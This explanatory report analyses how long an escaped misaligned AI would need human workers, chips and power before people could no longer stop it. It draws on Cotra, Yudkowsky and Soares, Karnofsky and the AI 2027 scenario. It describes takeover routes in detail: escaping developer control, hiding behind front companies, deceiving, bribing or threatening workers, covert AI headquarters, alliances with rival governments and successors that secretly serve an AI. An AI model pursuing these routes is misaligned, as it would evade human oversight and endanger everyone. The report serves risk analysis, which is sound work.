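# How long an escaped AI would depend on people before humans could no longer stop it

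## What the window is and when it closes

An AI that escaped from its developers would at first depend on people to make the computer chips it runs on, staff the buildings that house them and repair the electrical grid that powers them. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how long this dependence would last. They also disagree about how much safety it offers, because people might lose the ability to stop such an AI while it still needed them.

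The AI in question is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It *escapes* when it starts running on computers that its developers do not control and cannot simply switch off. The *window* is the time between the escape and the *point of no return*, after which nothing people can still do would restore control, whether or not anyone notices. Much of the debate concerns *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, but a less capable AI could also escape.

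Escape is a narrower term than "rogue deployment", which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses for sets of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment may run on the developer's own servers, where staff who find it can cut the power. It becomes an escape once copies run somewhere the developer cannot reach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

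"Loss of control" is the more common phrase, but writers use it in incompatible ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that some leave room for recovery while others imply there is no clear way back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control without any AI escaping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls the AI and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats the extremely costly and the impossible cases as separate situations that call for separate plans. This distinction fits the window, because regaining control may be extremely costly while the window is open and is impossible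 once it has closed.

### What a running AI needs

Large AI systems already operate at the scale of industrial plants. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a single data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and the main limits on AI are now power, cooling, water, optical links and grid connections. Data centres also depend on the chip industry. An *AI chip* is a processor built to train or run AI models, and a *fab* is a factory that makes chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a handful of firms dominate several stages of production, none of which can replace another. The table lists those stages alongside the more ordinary trades that keep a data centre running.

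| What the AI needs | Who supplies it today |
|---|---|
| AI chips | NVIDIA designs the leading ones; TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to making and packaging them |
| Machines for making chips | ASML, in the Netherlands, for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns; other specialist firms for the rest |
| High-bandwidth memory | A small group of Korean and US companies |
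| Servers | Manufacturers that assemble chips, circuit boards and power supplies |
| Data centres and cooling | A few large cloud companies, with the electricians, plumbers and technicians who look after pumps, chillers and water |
| Electricity | Power-plant crews, fuel suppliers, grid operators and line workers |
| Networks | Telecommunications companies and the crews that lay and mend optical fibre |
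| Spare parts and transport | Component makers, warehouses, ports, airlines and lorry drivers |
| Repair | Technicians on site, and engineers from the firms that built the equipment |

People appear in every row. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) counts specialised technical labour as part of AI's infrastructure, alongside chips and power lines. Some of what these workers know is *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has written down, so an AI could not get it by copying a company's files.

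Which of the things in the table an escaped AI needs depends on what it is trying to do. Gruetzemacher groups an AI's "survival dependencies" into data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to function at global scale, but that some of them would be enough for it to survive in one region. A single hidden copy on a stolen server needs electricity and a working machine, while an AI that means to multiply also needs chip fabs. Technical progress could reduce the dependence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that if capable AI came to require much less hardware, it would depend on the physical world about as little as ordinary software does.

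### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker forms

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines the point at which AI's dependence on people ends. A population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind it, is *self-sufficient* if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

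Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their hardware and its power supply, presumably with large numbers of robots. Growth would be harder. More efficient software could let them run extra copies on the same machines for a while, but after that the robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power sources for the chips. To continue indefinitely, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, deal with their own pollution and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

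The definition depends on what people have built and handed over to AI, as well as on what the AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots and still fail Cotra's test, because people had kept the job for themselves and the robots did not exist. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

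Some milestones short of full self-sufficiency are based on how many people AIs still need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, though she said she does not know the number and would like somebody to map it. She suggested tracking how the number falls and what skills the remaining people must have. At the low end, she imagined a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces and doing whatever an AI told them to do. This is *AI-directed human labour*, in which people do physical work using the AI's expertise. Lee agreed that something like this would come well before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take far more than a thousand people.

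The other family measures output. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagined removing every human from a sector of the economy and asked how much production would fall. In farming the answer has always been 100%, because tractors do nothing without people. She uses *adequacy* for the point when production would first fall by less than 100%, because the machines could keep some of it going by themselves, though badly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would raise output. For AI production, which includes everything from mines and fabs to power plants, adequacy is roughly where bare self-sufficiency begins.

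Adequacy matters more than parity for anyone hoping to stop an escaped AI, because until the AI reaches adequacy, a complete withdrawal of human labour would eventually shut it down. After that point, the AI would keep running without human labour, though its growth would slow, perhaps drastically.

### Three events that could close the window

The most obvious event that could close the window is the AI becoming self-sufficient, because people could then no longer stop it simply by refusing to work. Cotra notes that an AI would also need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

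The window could also close through *control of the workforce*, where the AI still needs people but can keep the ones it needs working for it through pay, deception, persuasion or force. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to control, especially in secret. Once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, as Cotra told Lee, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. Automation therefore makes the workforce easier to control well before the AI can do without it.

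In the remaining case, which may be called *immunity*, the AI can defeat or deter any attempt to stop it. Weapons could make it immune, and so could spreading copies of itself widely. Gruetzemacher describes a short phase after an escape in which a highly capable AI still relies on identifiable computers and has not yet set up redundant copies elsewhere. After that, switching off particular data centres is no longer enough, and the remaining measures are very damaging. The most drastic he considers is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Even that might only pause the AI, because dormant copies could start up again when the power came back. The shutdown would therefore have to last until people had found every copy or replaced the machines.

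Deterrence is hard to classify, because people who are afraid to shut an AI down are still able to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a mild version that requires no threats. If hospitals, banks and logistics rely on an AI, an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to turn it off and still find that it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems and people who remember how to run things by hand would make a shutdown less disruptive. It seems right to say that deterrence closes the window only if it lasts, since a government that hesitates for a month and then acts has only delayed the shutdown.

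These events combine into a simple piece of bookkeeping. The rule is this report's own, and serves to keep estimates of different things from getting mixed up:

usable window = min(*S*, *C*, *I*) − *D*

*S*, *C* and *I* are the times from the escape to self-sufficiency, to control of the workforce and to immunity. *D* is the time from the escape until people learn of it. If the result is zero or negative, people find out too late to stop the AI.

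In an invented example, an AI would need 6 years after its escape to become self-sufficient and 18 months to gain control of the workers it relies on, and it never becomes immune. Humans discover the escape after 4 months. The earliest closing event comes at 18 months, so the usable window is 18 − 4 = 14 months. If better robots cut the 6 years to 3, the window would still be 14 months, but discovering the escape two months sooner would extend it to 16.

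Because the window can close in several ways, uncertainty about when each might happen makes the expected window shorter than the averages suggest. Suppose control of the workforce is equally likely to come at 6 months or at 30, an average of 18, and immunity is equally likely to come at 12 months or at 60, an average of 36. If the two are independent, the earlier of them comes at 6, 6, 12 or 30 months with equal probability, an average of 13.5 months rather than 18.

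The rule is crude in other ways. It treats each event as if it certainly closed the window, which is cautious because people could still bomb the data centres of a barely self-sufficient AI, and an army outside the AI's influence could still seize a site whose workers were loyal to it. One event can also lead to another, since a controlled workforce can build robots or weapons. *D* is also hard to define, because noticing damage is different from knowing that an escaped AI caused it. In RAND's 2025 *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to identify who was behind the attack before shaping an international response. If an AI hid behind human front companies, *D* might last until somebody pieced the evidence together.

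### Forecast years and time since escape

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Such forecasts are counted from the day they are made, so they are not estimates of *S*, which is counted from an escape that might happen next year, in 2035, or never.

Subtracting the year of the escape from the year in Cotra's forecast could overestimate or underestimate how long the AI would depend on people. The forecast assumes that companies keep automating the physical and software sides of AI production in parallel, as they are now trying to do because it is profitable. An escape might interrupt that. Alarmed governments could halt robot factories, and the AI would then have to continue the work covertly or against opposition. But a very capable AI set on independence might also finish the automation sooner than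 profit-seeking companies would.

In the forecasts, *S* depends heavily on the state of the economy at the moment of escape. Suppose, again with invented figures, that self-sufficiency takes 10 million capable robots and that the stock of robots doubles every year (a *doubling time* of one year). If the AI escapes when there are 10,000 robots, the stock must double about ten times, which takes about ten years. If the same AI escapes when there are a million robots and the factories are no better, it needs a little over three years. The doubling time might also shrink once robots and factories could build more robots and factories. Writers on the subject call this accelerating growth in physical production an *industrial explosion*.

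The window is shorter if the economy is more automated when the AI escapes. The other events that close the window also come sooner, because the AI has fewer essential workers to control and people have less to fight back with if the army runs on AI. Cotra expects that by the time of supremacy in AI production, every country will rely wholly on an automated military, and taking over the world will be trivial for AI systems that want to. An estimate of the window is therefore of little use unless it states when the escape happens.

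### The point of no return can come early

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the date that matters to anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover is the day they can no longer significantly reduce the risk. That day may come years before the visible takeover people tend to picture, with machines giving orders and monopolising force. He credits the same thought to the philosopher Toby Ord, who used the example of climate change, where effects lag so far behind their causes that people can lose the chance to prevent the worst of them before they appear.

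Kokotajlo gives three examples, all set before any AI has conquered anything. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the problem seriously.

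These hypothetical cases show that the gap is possible, but not how long it would be. Other writers give figures for its length. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple as expecting an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years and human extinction only in 10 to 20. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, puts humanity's last plausible chance of control in December 2027, more than two years before the AIs turn on people.

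Kokotajlo's point of no return is also broader than the one that ends the window, because it covers the loss of influence over AI risk in general. In his example of the confined AI, it arrives before any escape. If an AI then escaped, the window might already be closed because the people with the power to act could not agree to use that power. He adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case the closing date in the bookkeeping rule marks the end of that decline.

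Some writers expect the window to close within days to months, because a superintelligence would quickly replace human industry with something like *molecular nanotechnology*, proposed machines that could build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Others expect it to close while the AI still needs human workers, because by then the AI would control those workers or be able to fend off everyone else. Those who doubt both views expect the window to stay open for years or decades, because robots, chip factories and unwritten know-how take a long time to replace.

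## The case for days to months: new technology in place of human industry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to use human industry only until it has invented something better. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. They think such an AI would skip most of the work of rebuilding the chip industry, the power grid and the trades that maintain them, which seems likely to take decades even for a very capable AI.

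A well-known statement of this idea is point 2 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, though he had been describing similar scenarios for years. He wrote that a powerful enough mind with almost any channel to the outside world would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, which relies on molecular nanotechnology, the AI goes online and gets commercial laboratories and an unwitting human helper to make a first crude molecular factory. It then uses the factory to build machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves out of the elements in the air, so it would need no mines, lorries or power lines.

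Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks earlier engineering studies had shown it to be physically possible, and he is not forecasting that events would follow this route. A flaw in one step of the example therefore wouldn't refute the general claim. But the example is the main concrete reason he gives for thinking a superintelligence could do so much, so the claim loses much of its support if nanotechnology turns out to be much harder than he thinks.

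### Fast minds and instant copies

The argument starts with speed of thought. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, human-style thinking could run about 10,000 times faster on a machine than in a brain. At that rate, an AI would do about 27 years of thinking in a day and 190 years in a week.

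Yudkowsky and Soares explain this figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean it as a claim about what physics allows with 2025 hardware, and nobody has measured an AI thinking at this speed. The estimate leaves out any computation a neuron does to determine whether it fires.

A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, though they don't think a copy is equivalent to a person. They argue that once AIs are clever enough to take over with a million copies, a million copies will soon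 be running.

Speed and copying are easy to confuse, as the arithmetic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows. AI in Context, a video channel run by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes it in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the channel's retelling. The book's fictional AI, Sable, thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 AI chips, which the book equates to fourteen thousand years of human thought. Most of that comes from the number of chips. Each chip produces a hundred vectors (the lists of numbers Sable thinks in) every second. If a vector is worth one word, each chip is only about 30 times faster than a person thinking at 200 words a minute, the rate the book assumes. The other chips help when a problem splits into parts that can run side by side, but much less when each step depends on the result of the last.

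### Borrowing human industry

An AI would still need a way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it can use human infrastructure until it develops "a more advanced means of rearranging matter". They write that it can run on existing computers and take control of existing machines. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories, and today's DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people. A superintelligence would start with the industrial economy that humans had to build from no tools at all.

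On this view, the AI does depend on people, but the size of the industry it depends on has little to do with how long the dependence lasts. A start-up that rents an office needs its landlord, but how soon it can move out doesn't depend on how many years the office tower took to build. Cotra's list of tasks for a growing AI population, from mining quartz to etching wafers, covers what an AI would have to do if it kept using human technology. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind needs its human-made chips to last only until it can make another kind of computer.

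*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* also casts doubt on whether guarding particular routes would help. It argues that even if people secured the whole internet and every DNA synthesis laboratory, a superintelligence would find another way, such as buying robots and having them build a secret laboratory. That may be right about who wins in the end. But buying robots and fitting out a laboratory takes longer than ordering from an existing one, so security measures could lengthen the window even if they didn't change the outcome.

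### What biology shows

Borrowing human industry shortens an AI's dependence on people only if there is something better to move to. The first evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* is algae, which show that tiny factories that copy themselves and can take instructions already exist. An alga can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and it runs on sunlight. Many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Inside each cell, molecular machines called ribosomes read genetic instructions and build whichever protein the instructions specify.

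Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than biology. Evolution works through small changes, most of which have to be useful on their own, so it cannot reach many good designs. It also builds mainly with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron.

To estimate what stronger materials would allow, they use Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a study of machines that would build things by moving atoms directly into place. They take it to show that sunlight-powered factories could double every hour and join together into larger structures such as power plants. Drexler also analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods. This matters because an AI that stopped relying on human-made chips would have to make its own computers, which algae don't do. Scientists have disputed Drexler's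 ideas since the 1990s, and nobody has built such a factory.

If somebody did build a machine that could copy itself, simple arithmetic suggests that it would multiply quickly. A diamond machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would weigh a few trillionths of a gram, and it would take about 78 doublings to get from one machine to a million tonnes of them. At one doubling an hour, that is a little over three days. At one every ten to twenty hours, the ordinary pace for algae, it is one to two months. This calculation leaves out the time needed to invent the first machine, as well as shortages of energy and materials, which would slow the growth, but it shows why people who accept the premise think in days or months.

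### The story of Sable

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* moves much more slowly than that. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and releases it to business customers within days. Copies of Sable escape by stealing the file that contains the AI and running it, unmonitored, on 2,000 chips. They spend two months quietly gathering money and human helpers. Three months later, they focus mainly on rival AI developers, whose work they sabotage. Sable then causes a pandemic, and over the next two years or so, AI and humanoid robots take over the work of people who have died.

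Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself without changing its goals. It rapidly becomes a superintelligence, and after about a week of experiments it has molecular factories that work better than ribosomes.

Sable relies on people almost to the end. Human intermediaries run its social media accounts and house its robots, bribed researchers give it access to laboratories, and ordinary workers maintain the infrastructure it runs on. It designs the pandemic so that it can choose whom to save, because it still needs some people. As the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review* (2025), Sable could not survive killing everyone early on, because no one would maintain the data centres. It has to wait for enough robots or for nanotechnology, whichever comes first.

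Sable takes about three years after its escape to become self-sufficient. The fast progress the scenario is famous for happens only in the last week, which begins when Sable becomes a superintelligence. A window of days to months therefore requires an AI that is already superintelligent when it escapes, or becomes so very soon afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a timeline this short entirely plausible. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" for Sable, the escaped AI in their story. Galvanic, the company that built Sable, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to the final chapter. Sable holds back because it has its own version of the alignment problem: it can't be sure that a smarter successor would want the same things. An AI that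 solved this problem sooner, or cared less about it, would reach that point faster.

Alexander doubts the sudden jump in ability at the start of the story. Galvanic has a new technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips, and he objects that the technique moves the story away from a world in which many competing AIs improve gradually over years. He has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this, and says he still doesn't understand why they expect a single AI to go from harmless to dangerous before anyone notices. If abilities grow gradually, an AI could escape long before it could design a molecular factory, and people would have that time to find it.

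A gradual path would not necessarily be safe, though. One of the alternative openings in *Why did you pick this setup?* has no breakthrough, and AI simply spreads through the economy until, one ordinary day, coordinated AIs can cut humans out. The window might be short in that case too, but the reason would be that people had already handed over so much of the economy.

### Which durations the authors give

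Readers often attach much shorter times to Yudkowsky's view than he and Soares do. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the scenarios Yudkowsky was known for a decade or two ago. A critical post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, gives an even shorter time. The table compares their figures with those in the book and its supplement.

| Duration | What it measures | Source |
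|---|---|---|
| About three years | Sable's progress from the laboratory to superintelligence | The book, as outlined by SuperSummary |
| About a week | A superintelligent Sable developing molecular factories | The book, as outlined by SuperSummary |
| One hour | The doubling time of Drexler-style factories | The supplement |
| Under three days | Self-copying machines consuming all life on Earth | A calculation by Robert Freitas, cited in the supplement |
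| Three hours to thirty days | Possible physical limits on the same process | The supplement |
| Days, weeks or perhaps months | An unimpressive AI becoming a superintelligence | Byrnes, describing others' scenarios |
| Hours or days | An AI becoming vastly more intelligent | *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* |

The two readers' figures measure how fast an AI gets smarter, before it has built anything. Most of the short figures from Yudkowsky and Soares measure how fast machines multiply once they exist. The closest thing to an estimate for the step in between, building the first machines, is Sable's week. That figure comes from a story, and *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the story's exact technologies speculative. Long before the book, Yudkowsky had also suggested a week, counted from when a fast AI could first solve the protein folding problem. He gave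 that AI a millionfold advantage in speed and said that he was only imagining the scenario. The image in *AGI Ruin* of everyone on Earth dying "within the same second" describes the final attack, not how long the preparations take.

The authors don't commit themselves because they think a conflict with a superintelligence would be like a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which a player can predict losing but not Stockfish's moves. They also say that humanity would lose even if nothing like nanotechnology were possible, and they wrote Sable's takeover so that it doesn't depend on such technology. This makes their main conclusion harder to refute but gives less support to a short window, because a superintelligence that was certain to win might still take years to do so.

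### How far thinking can replace experiment

This case lacks a figure for how long it would take to invent the first machine. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour.

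The same calculation for research shows how much the timeline depends on waiting for experiments. Suppose, using invented figures, that people would need 18 years of thinking and 2 years of waiting for experiments to develop a molecular factory. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in 16 hours but still have to wait two years. To finish within a month, it would have to cut the waiting about 24-fold, and thinking even faster would help only if it let the AI find ways to do that.

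Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI might avoid waiting for a slow experiment. It might find the answer in old data or devise a quicker test. It might run many rough tests at once, build equipment that works faster than human technicians, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct. They cite the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years but finished in thirteen, after better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two. They also cite general relativity, which they say careful thinkers could recognise as correct before the eclipse test of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

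Both examples support the general point, but neither comes close to showing that years of laboratory work can shrink to days. The genome project still took 13 years. Einstein needed little data to find a compact law, but designing a molecular factory means working out what huge numbers of atoms will do under laws that are already known. In his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus grants that the book's methods could produce very large speed-ups, but he thinks inventing microscopic self-copying factories might still be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

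Early on, the AI would also have to work through people. The critical post *Contra EY* argues that until an AI has machines of its own, it needs people, who are slow and error-prone, to do its laboratory work. The book, as Kraus quotes it, answers that a superintelligence would "use its very first experiments to build faster laboratories and faster tools". The time this takes depends largely on how many rounds of experiments must come first, one after another. If each round through a human laboratory takes two weeks, five rounds take ten weeks and a hundred take nearly four years. Running more experiments in parallel shortens the total only if it reduces the number of rounds.

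*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to estimate development times. Researchers would define a technology precisely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then work out how long development would take. Yudkowsky and Soares have not done this for molecular factories. They call the task "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and say they don't expect the testing to take all that long.

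## The case that control is lost while the AI still needs people

An AI that never invented a molecular factory would need miners, electricians and chip workers for a long time. Some researchers think people could lose control of it anyway, because an AI that depends on people's labour doesn't have to obey them. Rulers have always depended on workers. Joseph Stalin could not have run a power station or brought in a harvest, but the people who could had almost no say in what he did. Cotra also says AIs could hold power while people still do key physical tasks.

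In other cases, people have stopped a takeover by refusing to work. In March 1920, right-wing putschists seized Berlin, but workers went on general strike, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the putsch collapsed within days. The strikers knew who had taken power, and they stopped work together. To avoid the same outcome, an AI would have to keep its workers from finding out whom they were serving, or from stopping all at once.

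### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

An early version of this view does not assume superintelligence. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked what AIs no smarter than people could do if there were enough of them and they all worked against humanity.

He starts from the premise that training a large AI takes far more computing power than running it. He took estimates from an earlier report by Cotra and assumed that human-level AI arrives around 2036. From these, he calculated that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, which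 might bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for attempts to switch off their servers by setting up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies would rent or buy the site in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to spot. Once the AIs there had enough weapons and supporters, governments would hesitate to attack, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

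Hundreds of millions of copies could write software, trade shares and design weapons, but without robots they couldn't replace a single pump, so the number of copies matters less than it seems to. That number also depends heavily on how much computing power each copy uses. The essay's discussion of a headquarters is more useful because it explains how AIs without bodies could get people to shelter them.

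### Why people would work for an AI

The simplest way for an AI to get people's help is to pay them. An AI that can do skilled work remotely can earn money and hire people through ordinary companies. Most of those people would not need to know who was paying them, since an electrician who wires a warehouse seldom knows much about the tenant. Deception could also work on a larger scale. Karnofsky imagines AIs faking what a company's staff see, so that the staff think the AIs are earning profits while the AIs actually use the company's servers as their headquarters.

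Threats would make sense for a small number of important people, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Karnofsky adds that the AIs could also promise, perhaps truthfully, that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

*AI 2027* assumes less about AI persuasion than its reputation implies. It leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and its story doesn't depend on the answer. The AI in the story does ordinary lobbying, trading favours and giving better advice than anyone else can. *AI 2027* suggests the plot would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

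Good advice may be the hardest of these to resist, because an official can take it without being fooled or bribed. In the scenario's *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people who use the AI outperform rivals who refuse to. The people left in senior posts are then mostly those who rely on it. This seems plausible for competing companies and politicians. It is less convincing for a judge with a secure post, or for a technician who can stop helping the AI simply by staying at home.

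An AI with this sort of influence would need to sway only the relatively few officials, executives and officers who could order everyone else to stop, rather than manage tens of millions of workers. The workers would carry on because their employers still paid them.

### The race ending of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in April 2025. In both, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AIs while a Chinese rival stays two months behind. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have strong but circumstantial evidence that the newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The table follows the "race" ending, in which the company carries on.

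| Date | What happens | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the evidence. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | Permission, computers and power |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the US president turns them down. | The same |
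| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. This is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. | The same, and people could probably still "pull the plug" |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 far surpasses people in every field. It persuades the military to speed up an arms build-up, and new industrial zones spring up with an AI as their planner. | Builders, who take its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and supplies from human mines and factories |
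| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month. | Supplies from the human economy |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor and present it as a peace deal. Late in the year, people realise they are obsolete. | A few niche goods |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. | Nothing |

The point of no return comes about two and a half years before the takeover, and for much of that time the AI still needs human labour. The authors expect the zones' economy to double in about a year or less, but Kokotajlo and Lifland note that it would at first depend on shipments from the human economy. The miners and lorry drivers who supply it could in principle halt it, but nobody with the authority to organise that wants to, because the AI appears to be making everyone rich and safe.

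In the scenario "AI 2027", an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup in December 2027. It chooses not to, because people could probably still shut it down if they tried. "AI 2027" nevertheless puts the end of human control at about this point, because from then on the people who could order a shutdown trust the AI too much to do it.

In this scenario, the evidence against Agent-4 becomes public in October, which leaves two or three months in which people know enough to act and still can. They lose because a close vote and a rejected treaty use up that time, not because the AI stays hidden. In the scenario's other ending, which starts from the same vote, humans stay in control.

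### How the authors have changed their dates

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that any one detail could be unlikely.

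Lifland and Kokotajlo have since checked their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Their forecasts moved earlier over the same year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

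The biggest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They estimate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

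These forecasts are about when AI will become good at research and office work, not when people would lose control of it. In the story, Agent-5 gains unbreakable influence about two months after its first use inside the company, and the takeover comes two and a half years after that. Those intervals depend on guesses about politics and factories, and faster AI research is little evidence for those guesses.

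### If the AI has to hide

Agent-5 does all of this with permission and never escapes. In a note on this choice, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that a misaligned AI would probably stay where it was, because somebody would eventually notice an escape and that drawback would outweigh the benefits. They also give reasons they might be wrong. The AI might find it hard to build a successor that shared its goals. Being caught might do it little harm if developers in a race made only hasty repairs to the copies left behind. Copies outside the data centre could also act faster and more aggressively, because they would no longer need anyone's approval.

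An escaped AI would lack most of what makes Agent-5's rise so quick. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 its computers, and officials ask for its advice. An AI in hiding would have to earn or steal its computing power, and it could advise officials only by posing as a person or as another AI that they trust. It also could not build anything like the industrial zones in secret, because no front company could hide the production of a million robots a month. *AI 2027* is therefore better evidence of what an escaped AI could do than of how quickly it could do it.

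The AI would have to stay small, like Karnofsky's headquarters, or find a powerful protector. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the second possibility to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés fled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with its rivals and destroyed the city with an army of mostly native soldiers. American defence officials in the scenario fear that a rogue AI would ally with their country's adversaries in the same way. A government that accepted such an alliance could guard the AI's data centres with its own troops. The AI could then stop hiding while still depending on people for everything physical, and other countries would have to risk a war to switch it off.

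### Why an AI might wait

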